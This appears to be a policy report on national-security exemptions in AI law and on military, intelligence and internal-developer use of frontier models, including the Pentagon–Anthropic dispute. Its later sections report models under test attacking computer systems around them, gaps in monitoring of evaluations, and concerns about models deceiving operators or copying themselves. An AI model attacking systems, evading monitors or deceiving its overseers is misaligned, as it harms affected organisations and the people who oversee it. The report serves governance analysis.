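South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security, and leaves the government to specify by presidential decree which AI qualifies. On an ordinary reading, AI must meet both conditions, so a commercial chatbot on an army network would stay under the Act because it was not developed only for defence or security. The exemption covers "AI" in general, which avoids the question raised by the EU's AI Act of whether an exemption for AI systems also covers models. A foreign reviewer could read the decree and ask which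 ministry decides doubtful cases.

The United States has no federal law that gives a civilian regulator general authority over frontier models, so defence work has little to be exempted from. The exemptions appear instead in rules on the government's own use of AI. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 (M-25-21) sets rules for how agencies manage risky uses of AI, but does not cover AI in "national security systems". A federal statute defines these as systems used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons, and others critical to military or intelligence missions, excluding routine business software such as payroll. Systems that handle classified information also qualify.

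The American exemption therefore depends on what a system does and whether it is secret. An ordinary payroll program at the Pentagon would not qualify. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems, which bans some uses and requires extra checks on high-impact ones. Both documents are executive policy, which a president can replace without a vote in Congress, so a reviewer would have to check which version was in force at the time.

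California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety information but lets them redact it to protect national security. A reviewer could at least see that a company had redacted something.

Britain also has no general AI statute. Regulators apply the laws they already have, which contain their own exemptions. The Data Protection Act 2018, for example, exempts uses of personal data that are necessary to safeguard national security or for defence purposes. It also sets separate rules for the intelligence services, and the civilian Information Commissioner supervises compliance with them. A British intelligence system that processes personal data may therefore have a civilian supervisor for its use of that data, but not for whether the model is dangerous.

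China regulates AI through several narrower measures. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an army's internal model even without a military exemption. China's cybersecurity and data security laws leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Reviewers could learn from the published laws that the Commission is in charge, but the civilian Cyberspace Administration could not answer questions on the Commission's behalf.

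Such exemptions are common among smaller AI powers too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* leaves out defence and national security because the rules there are often unpublished. Neither a researcher nor a foreign reviewer could tell a secret rule from one that does not exist, so finding few military AI rules would be poor evidence that a government had few.

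### A public model used by an army

The four cases that follow are invented, and they mostly use EU law because its text is the most detailed.

In the first case, an army's planning staff use a general-purpose model that anyone can buy. The AI Office has authority over the developer and the model but not over the planning work, which is exclusively military. A reviewer could ask for the Office's file on the model and judge whether officials had examined the model properly.

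A reviewer could usefully ask how the army's version of a product differs from the public one. Did the developer loosen any safeguards for government customers, and did it tell the regulator? If the regulator orders a fix, must the developer also send it to the army? The regulator may not know, and reporting that would be more informative than noting that the law has a defence exemption.

In the United States and Britain, no civilian body has general authority over even the public version. An AI safety institute might have tested it by agreement, but could not order a fix.

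### A copy trained on secret data

In the second case, a contractor fine-tunes the same model (trains it further) on intercepted messages. The resulting system serves only an intelligence agency, so it falls outside the AI Act. The AI Office still has a file on the original model, but the file describes the model before the secret training.

Under European Commission guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties of their own. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. In that case the contractor would have no duties as a provider, even if the AI Act's exclusion does not cover models at all.

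A small amount of training can still matter for safety. It could stop a model from refusing dangerous requests or make it better at attacking computer networks. The computation test would miss both changes, in a civilian company or a secret one.

Under South Korea's wording, the copy's exemption depends instead on whether it counts as a separate piece of AI. The contractor developed the copy only for national security, but the original developer built most of it for ordinary customers.

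A peer reviewer could not ask to see an intelligence agency's copy of a model or its tests, but could ask when a modified model needs a new file and who must warn the agency if researchers find a dangerous fault in the original. The reviewer could also ask whether the developer keeps a record of copies it can no longer update. The regulator could have a rule about such copies even if the developer had to keep the customer's name secret.

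### A model trained by the state from scratch

In the third case, a defence ministry designs a model, trains it in its own data centre and uses it only for military planning. The model is military AI under both of Trager and colleagues' tests. It is also outside the AI Act, because the system has an exclusively military purpose and the ministry never places the model on the market.

Only the defence side of government has authority over military and intelligence AI. In some countries a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector supervises its work. In others the ministry that wants a model also decides whether it is safe, as Britain's Atomic Energy Authority did with its reactors at Windscale. If peer reviewers asked the civilian regulator about a military model, it could truthfully say that it had no file and did not know whether there should be one.

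Reviewers could still reasonably ask the civilian regulator where the exemption ends, because the answers concern its own remit. For example, they could ask whether any duty on data centres to report large training runs covers government sites, or commercial sites that a ministry rents. They could also ask whether a contractor's engineers who move from a military project to a civilian one can bring the model's code with them.

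Trager and colleagues saw this case as less pressing in 2023. They noted that private companies produced the overwhelming majority of leading models, and cited estimates that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022 while American firms invested about $47 billion. These figures are old and cover investment in AI generally rather than the cost of training frontier models, but they help explain why the proposed civilian reviews seemed likely to cover most of the risk.

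### A military system later sold to police

In the fourth case, a company builds a system that finds suspicious people in military drone footage, and five years later sells it to a city's police. The AI Act does not apply during those five years, but it does apply to the police version. The civilian authority the country has chosen to supervise AI in law enforcement can then demand the documentation.

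Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, points out that an exclusively military system would not have gone through the Act's conformity assessment, which covers matters such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. The paperwork a regulator would review may therefore not exist. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told her that a check at the point of sale comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or trained the system. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that military systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice.

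An army can test carefully whether an AI system works in a war zone without ever checking whether it treats the residents of a city fairly. If the training data are classified, the company selling the system may also be unable to show them to the civilian authority. A strict authority would then have to refuse the sale, and a peer reviewer could ask whether it had ever done so.

Nobody at EU level follows these systems from military to civilian use. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, is supporting an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce and a €13.5 million project on cyber defence. According to Besliu, no single EU institution has authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end. She does not report that any of them has reached a police force.

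The 2026 revision delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including many that police use, until December 2027. The Act's bans already apply to police systems. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling others of the same design without meeting them. It is unclear whether an earlier sale to an army would count as that first sale. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use, so the grace period should not last indefinitely for police.

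Peer reviewers can check more in this case than in the others. They can ask how the authority learns that a product was once military, ask to see a file, and check whether the police waited for approval. A drone-footage classifier probably isn't frontier AI, but a general-purpose model that the army had adapted might be.

### Why governments want the exemptions

The EU justifies the exclusion by citing its founding treaty, which leaves national security to member states. For defence, lawmakers added that public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) attributes the strengthened exclusion to the Council, where national governments wanted to protect the EU's strategic autonomy and their own powers over security. It also defends the exclusion, arguing that rules for autonomous weapons need to be international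 because a regional ban would bind only Europeans.

Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the treaty required so broad an exclusion. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecommunications companies that stored customers' data for security purposes. The Court of Justice held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable simply by invoking national security. Constantino and van der Linden conclude that the EU could have regulated at least some of this AI.

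Dutch law already requires the country's intelligence services to attend to the accuracy and quality of their data and to use trustworthy algorithms. These duties resemble parts of the AI Act, so a second set of rules might add little. But this argument rests on Dutch law, and the exemption also covers states with a poor record of supervising their intelligence services.

International humanitarian law is a weak substitute for an AI regulator. It governs conduct in war, and as Constantino and van der Linden observe, enforcement often comes years after the harm, if at all. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions does require states to review the legality of new weapons before using them, but a model that drafts intelligence summaries or writes code for a defence ministry probably would not count as a weapon, however capable it was.

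Governments also have strategic reasons for exempting defence and intelligence work, and these would remain even if every treaty changed. Governments do not want rivals to learn what their models can do, which data the models use or where they fail, and records held by a civilian regulator would give spies another target. Commanders fear that a licensing process will slow them down while an opponent has no such process.

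Another reason to start with civilian AI, Trager and colleagues argue, is that arms control tends to be slow and often fails, so waiting for it could delay rules that are possible now. They still call military regulation urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel. They also expect civilian rules to improve military AI indirectly, because armies buy civilian technology and people may come to expect the same reliability from both. This is plausible when an army uses a publicly available model, but it offers little reassurance about a model that the state trains from scratch.

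### Where national security ends

The AI Act covers police work but not national security work, so its scope depends on how the two are distinguished. The Court of Justice describes national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including from terrorism. Vogiatzoglou shows that EU law defines public security, which is the responsibility of the police, in much the same terms. The court distinguishes the two by treating threats to national security as especially serious and present or foreseeable, and risks to public security as general and permanent.

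That may help a judge who looks back at one operation. But a developer has to classify a product before anyone uses it, and cannot know whether the threats it will help to detect are foreseeable or merely permanent. A counter-terrorism police unit and a domestic intelligence service may also investigate the same suspect with the same software, although the Act covers only the police unit's use.

Intelligence agencies and police also share information. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an AI tool that wrongly flags someone to an intelligence agency, leading to surveillance and a prosecution. If the police receive only the agency's written report, they may never have used an AI system, and it is not obvious that the Act would apply at any stage. The defendant would have trouble discovering that AI was involved.

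Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the national security label to cover areas such as border control. Vogiatzoglou mentions the Pegasus affair, in which European governments invoked national security after it emerged that agencies had used spyware against people including journalists and politicians. She argues that the AI Act conflicts with the *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, which limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, because the Act also exempts private contractors.

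The conflict is less certain than she suggests, because the court was interpreting older privacy legislation and EU lawmakers can generally give a new statute a narrower scope. Her point is stronger for personal data. Data protection law still applies when an agency obtains data from companies that EU law covers, so a data protection authority may have some power over a system that is outside the AI regulator's remit. A peer review that covers only the AI regulator would miss that power.

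Vogiatzoglou suggests that building AI only for national security to avoid the Act might not be profitable. She thinks companies that sell to both civilian and national security customers will need two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 seems to allow a simpler approach, in which a company sells one compliant product to everyone. An agency with unusual requirements could still pay for a special version, and frontier developers may find it worthwhile to build one.

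The AI Act has no exemption certificate, so a company or agency decides for itself whether its system is exempt, and the regulator can challenge that decision only if it hears about the system. Britain's data protection law has a more visible procedure. A minister can sign a certificate that the national security exemption is necessary, people directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, and the Information Commissioner publishes a record of the certificates. The certificates do not describe how the systems work, but a foreign reviewer can count them and ask why the number has risen.

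## Frontier AI models in military and intelligence service

The American armed forces use commercial frontier models widely, including in the war with Iran. More is public about American military AI than about any other country's, partly because the Pentagon often announces its progress and partly because an AI company and a news outlet sued it. China, Britain and Israel have disclosed less, so it is hard to compare how much military AI each of them uses.

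### American contracts and platforms

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official announcements gave few details. The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis for the AI tools on the department's classified networks.

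The records included only one contract for a classified deployment, OpenAI's, and in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for similar contracts with the other companies. In a companion article, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse a request. Foreign reviewers could not count on seeing such documents, since getting them took a lawsuit even in a country with a freedom of information law.

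In May 2026 the department reached agreements to run AI companies' products on its secret and top-secret networks. The time needed to approve a product for such a network reportedly fell from 18 months or more to under three months. This may partly reflect less bureaucracy rather than weaker checks. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

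Most military staff access frontier AI through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three may handle sensitive but not classified information.

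Before GenAI.mil, about 80,000 people in the department used AI, according to its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). By September, more than two million people had used it in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

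These totals count someone who filled in one travel form the same as someone who used the platform all day. The figure in the headline of Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, is probably a better guide to how many people rely on the platform. Neither number measures danger, because most of the work is planning, administration and other paperwork.

A Pentagon task force and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But an official complained in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems.

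The most sensitive known use is in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts use Maven to find and sort satellite images, drone footage and other data. They then feed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and use the results in short briefs for their superiors. The BBC's sources said the military used Claude in operations against Iran. Some American allies also share intelligence through Maven, so one country's choice of model can affect what another country's officers read.

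None of these accounts describes a model firing a weapon by itself. A model that proposes targets could still contribute to a wrongful attack if officers had little time to check the targets.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls the new versions of ChatGPT and Grok "military-tuned" but does not explain what the tuning involved. It might have been further training on military material, or only different instructions, safeguards and security settings. Anthropic was a little more specific in June 2025, when it announced Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, and said the models refused less often when given classified material.

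### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic was the first frontier developer whose models the American government used for classified work. Its original terms placed several restrictions on military use. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's court petition. According to the petition, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special government policy, and in September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

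The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. A senior official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that there was a large grey area around both restrictions, and that the department could not negotiate each use with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block one. This worry is reasonable, because an officer should not first learn during an operation what the software refuses to do.

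The argument for restricting the use of AI in surveillance is that the law was not written with AI in mind. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains that the government can already collect a great deal about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. Each record may reveal little, but a model could combine millions of them into profiles of individuals. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule that out. Anthropic also considered fully autonomous weapons unsafe.

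The weakness in Anthropic's position is that a contract binds only one supplier. If the government can buy a similar model elsewhere without the restriction, Americans gain little protection from surveillance. Congress could restrict every supplier and agency at once, but the contract dispute arose because it had not done so.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later appeal judgment, gives the sequence of events. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain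 risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Officials normally apply this designation to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

### Two court rulings

The Pentagon issued designations under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of them on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

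Lin made her decision permanent on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before the ban. An internal memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level.

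Lin also rejected the government's argument that Anthropic might keep a hidden way into its models after delivery. She found that the company had no such access to models on national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she thought other government conduct was inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, and officials later kept discussing possible work with its newer model, Mythos.

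The other case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case refers to "any person". The majority decided that this could include a supplier with no hostile intent.

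The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but was concerned that the company trained restrictions into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. The judges found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more such restrictions, even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. They treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before the ban as harmless.

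The rulings are legally compatible, and the appeals judges said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other law. But their reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

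A supplier that reads the judgment cautiously might remove refusals from its military version, including some that protect against dangerous mistakes. The court did not require this, and a contract could instead list the refusals that both sides want.

### Moving to other suppliers

Replacing Claude took longer than the order allowed. In March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

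On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. He blamed the department for relying on a single model, which might have fallen behind its competitors even without a dispute. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

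The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the work said that Claude had still been in use the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, though both may be partly right if some Maven functions had moved off Claude and others had not. Knowledgeable people disagreed about which model was running on one of the department's most important systems, and a foreign reviewer would have had no way to settle the question.

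By 20 November 2026, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. The government had opposed rehearing two days earlier, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear it because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to base a prediction on.

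Michael said the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces remarks in which he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much wider than the two in the court judgments. He may have been describing Anthropic's older terms.

The ban covers the Pentagon and the work that contractors do for it. Contractors must remove Claude from that work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and on 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement that gives government bodies a 40% discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude.

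### China, Britain and Israel

Evidence about China comes mainly from research papers, procurement notices and company publicity, which show what the armed forces want more clearly than what they use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, Meta's publicly downloadable model, into a tool for military questions called ChatBIT. The version of Llama they used was small and already dated. Nobody outside China has established that the army put ChatBIT into service.

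DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, appears more often in recent evidence. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that Chinese military procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times, a figure Reuters could not verify. The state-owned arms maker Norinco also advertised a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Although tenders may not lead to purchases and advertisements may exaggerate, together they make military use of commercial Chinese models very likely. They do not show how widespread that use is or which versions the army uses for secret work.

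Britain publishes more about its policies than about the AI models it uses. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a contract worth about £400 million for a secure cloud that can operate without an internet connection. It could run frontier models on classified data, but the contract is not evidence that it does. The ministry also uses Palantir's software. There is even less public information about language models at Britain's intelligence agencies.

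There is better evidence of use in war for Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Use started from a low base, and the figure does not separate work on targets from translation or transcription.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's cloud. Here too, a private supplier restricted a military customer without an order from an AI regulator, after journalists gave it information about the customer that it had not found itself.

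### Adapted models and models that states train

Most known military systems are adapted from commercial or openly available models. The state controls the military copy, but a company did most of the work that made the model capable. Each American contract is capped at $200 million, which is probably less than the full cost of developing a frontier model from scratch.

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence organisation, was building a language model with a large collection of intercepted Arabic conversations. A former officer said the training material came to about 100 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Israeli data set was around 1% of that size, but the model could have been useful for surveillance without being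 near the frontier.

None of these cases is a frontier-scale model that a state trained from scratch for its own armed forces or intelligence services. But they are only a few prominent examples from four countries, so they cannot rule one out. To train one, a government would need many thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and some of the few engineers who know how to run such a project. It might hide the model's purpose by renting a commercial data centre, but hiding the whole effort would be harder.

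A state could also get its own frontier model without training it itself. It could pay a company to train one to its specification and supply it to nobody else, or take over a company's existing model in an emergency. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic makes a takeover seem less far-fetched. Civilian officials might then have complete records on the model up to the day of the takeover and none afterwards.

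### Weapons reviews and test offices

Several bodies inside government supervise the American military's AI, and some can see far more than a civilian regulator could. They mostly check whether a system works, is used legally and protects secrets. Few routinely check for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons, or for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it.

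Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives the review because of urgent military need. Developers must show that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, test the weapon realistically, and reduce the risk that a failure causes an unintended attack.

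The directive therefore covers one kind of loss of control, in which a weapon selects the wrong target or keeps attacking when it should stop. It does not require anyone to test whether a general-purpose model would deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. It also excludes cyber capabilities, although models that can break into networks are among the most worrying. A chatbot that suggests targets to an analyst would probably not need the senior officials' approval either, because a person later decides whether to fire.

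Britain and the United States both carry out separate legal reviews, but these cover only weapons and check only whether they are lawful. Britain's 2024 military policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, is broader and requires officials to assess the risks of AI throughout its life and to name people responsible for it. These assessments could include loss of control if assessors think to consider it, but the policy is mainly about making AI safe and reliable for its intended military use.

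The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major systems are effective, suitable and able to survive in realistic conditions, and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. The office also examines whether an enemy could hack a system. It could discover that a model gives bad advice or fails under pressure, but it does not normally test whether the model itself could hack other systems. Its tests concentrate on large acquisition programmes, so not every use of a chatbot goes through them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46.

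Security approval is narrower still, covering whether a model on a classified network protects secret data and resists intrusion. A model can meet those requirements and still be able to help a user make a weapon. The secure network limits the harm a misbehaving model could do outside it, but the information and systems inside may be unusually valuable.

### Inspectors general and Congress

The department's inspector general can audit programmes, question officials and read classified records. The intelligence agencies have their own inspectors. Any of these inspectors might investigate whether staff used AI for illegal surveillance or whether a contractor hid test failures. They are also free to examine dangerous capabilities, but as auditors and investigators they would need to borrow specialists to test a frontier model.

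Inspectors general also have limited independence. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon inspector general's work on sensitive operations or intelligence to protect national security, provided that Congress gets an explanation. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many others in January 2025.

Congressional committees on defence and intelligence have broader powers. They can hold closed hearings, demand reports and withhold funding. In the annual defence law passed in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The committee must consider the risks of such systems and report by the end of January 2027. Its remit comes closer to covering loss of control than those of the weapons reviewers or the test office,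 though its job is to plan rather than to test each model before use. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents.

The committees depend heavily on what the department tells them. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports that Congress had asked for. Using a model to draft a report is fine if someone who knows the subject checks it. Otherwise, errors that no official noticed could reach Congress in a fluent account of a programme.

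### Classified tests of dangerous capabilities

Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models on classified systems to learn whether they could reveal information useful for making a nuclear weapon. Private companies cannot fully run these tests alone because few of their staff are allowed to see the secrets needed to judge the answers. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic also built a filter to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

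The American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set up a group in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks. The group included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and others. Its subjects included nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute works with the defence ministry's scientific laboratory on similar questions.

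In both countries, these arrangements mainly assess what commercial models could help an attacker do; they are not meant for approving military deployments. Testing the public version of a model may still help the army, because hacking skill or a tendency to evade instructions could carry over into the military copy. However, the copy would need retesting after any changes.

The American contracts may be another source of warnings. *Perilous Surrender*, a Savage Minds commentary strongly critical of military AI, quotes contract wording that calls for the companies to help the Pentagon forecast the risks of coming models and avoid "strategic surprise". It is unclear from the quoted passage whether anyone must test for those risks before the department uses a new model, or what happens if the forecast is bad.

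## AI models used inside the companies that build them

Companies have usually put their models to some use internally before supplying them to armies and intelligence agencies, and they never sell some of their other models. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Most of what outsiders know about these internal uses and incidents comes from the companies themselves.

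### Two definitions of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the same test but adds that the system must already be doing useful work, so a tool that engineers are still building counts as in development.

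Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider the exclusive-use test too narrow. For them, a model counts if it performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers can also use it. These tasks shape the company's AI research or the infrastructure behind it, and include writing training code, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core systems. Charnock and colleagues call a model that only its developer can use "unreleased", and treat it as a related but separate problem.

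The definitions conflict on some important cases. Anyone can buy Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and Anthropic's engineers also use it on the company's own software. That work is clearly privileged, but it seems to fail the exclusive-use test. Kwon and Casper still use Claude Code as their opening example. Their definition probably allows this because it covers AI systems, not models. A copy of Claude Code with access to Anthropic's private code is available only to Anthropic, even though the model inside it is sold to the public. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much private access makes a public product an internal system.

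The same question applies to Codex, a programming agent that OpenAI sells. OpenAI says its researchers have also used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models.

Meta's TestGen-LLM is the opposite case. It passes the exclusive-use test because Meta used it only internally, to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook. It probably fails the privileged-work test, because testing social media apps does not shape AI research. Charnock and colleagues would also exclude a powerful model that studied users' private behaviour to keep them on a social network longer, although Kwon and Casper count this as a high-stakes internal use.

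The exclusive-use test gives its oddest result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's staff used it widely during the later stages of its development. In April 2026 the company gave a few providers of critical infrastructure access but withheld the model from general release, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. Under the test, internal deployment ended when those providers got access, although the staff's work had not changed.

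For a review of regulators, it is more useful to count any real work a model does inside its developer as internal use, even if the model is also on sale. This definition covers Claude Code, TestGen-LLM and Mythos Preview. Reviewers should still ask separately about unreleased models, because independent researchers cannot buy access to them to test what they can do.

### Training and evaluation runs

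Internal deployment is only one part of pre-release activity. During training, the company changes the model. In an evaluation, staff give the model tasks to find out what it can do or how it behaves. In internal deployment, they give it tasks because they have a use for the output.

These differences used to matter less, because a model in training mostly produced text that nobody acted on. Developers now also train models by having them attempt long tasks with software tools, so a mistake during training can affect real computers. OpenAI runs many of these tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems.

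OpenAI also monitored its models more closely at some stages of development than at others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, before July 2026, automated monitors checked the written reasoning of models in many of the company's main training runs and in most internal coding work. The monitors did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations in which its worst known incident took place. A regulator that asked OpenAI only about internal deployment would have heard only about work that was well monitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above a set capability level use tools in training or evaluation.

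### How harm can arise before release

Internal versions of a model often have fewer safeguards than the commercial version. Commercial models refuse many harmful requests, and separate filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Researchers inside a company may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Testers have a good reason to switch off filters, because they need to know what the model could do without them. Stix and colleagues suggest a worse reason for having fewer safeguards, which is that they can make a model less useful, and a company has less commercial reason to protect its own staff from a fault than to protect its customers.

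Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they were speculating about the safeguards on internal models. OpenAI has since published a measurement. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model would attack the computer systems around it during a cybersecurity evaluation. Running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT customers could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. The figure is OpenAI's own, but even a tenfold difference would make a file on the commercial product a poor guide to the version inside the company.

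Internal models can also have access that no customer gets. An ordinary chatbot cannot run programs on its developer's servers, but a research agent inside the company may be able to read private code, change it, start training runs and assign work to other AI systems. Each permission adds a risk. An agent that can read code may leak it, and one that can write code may introduce a fault. If the agent can also run what it writes, the fault may take effect before anyone reviews the code.

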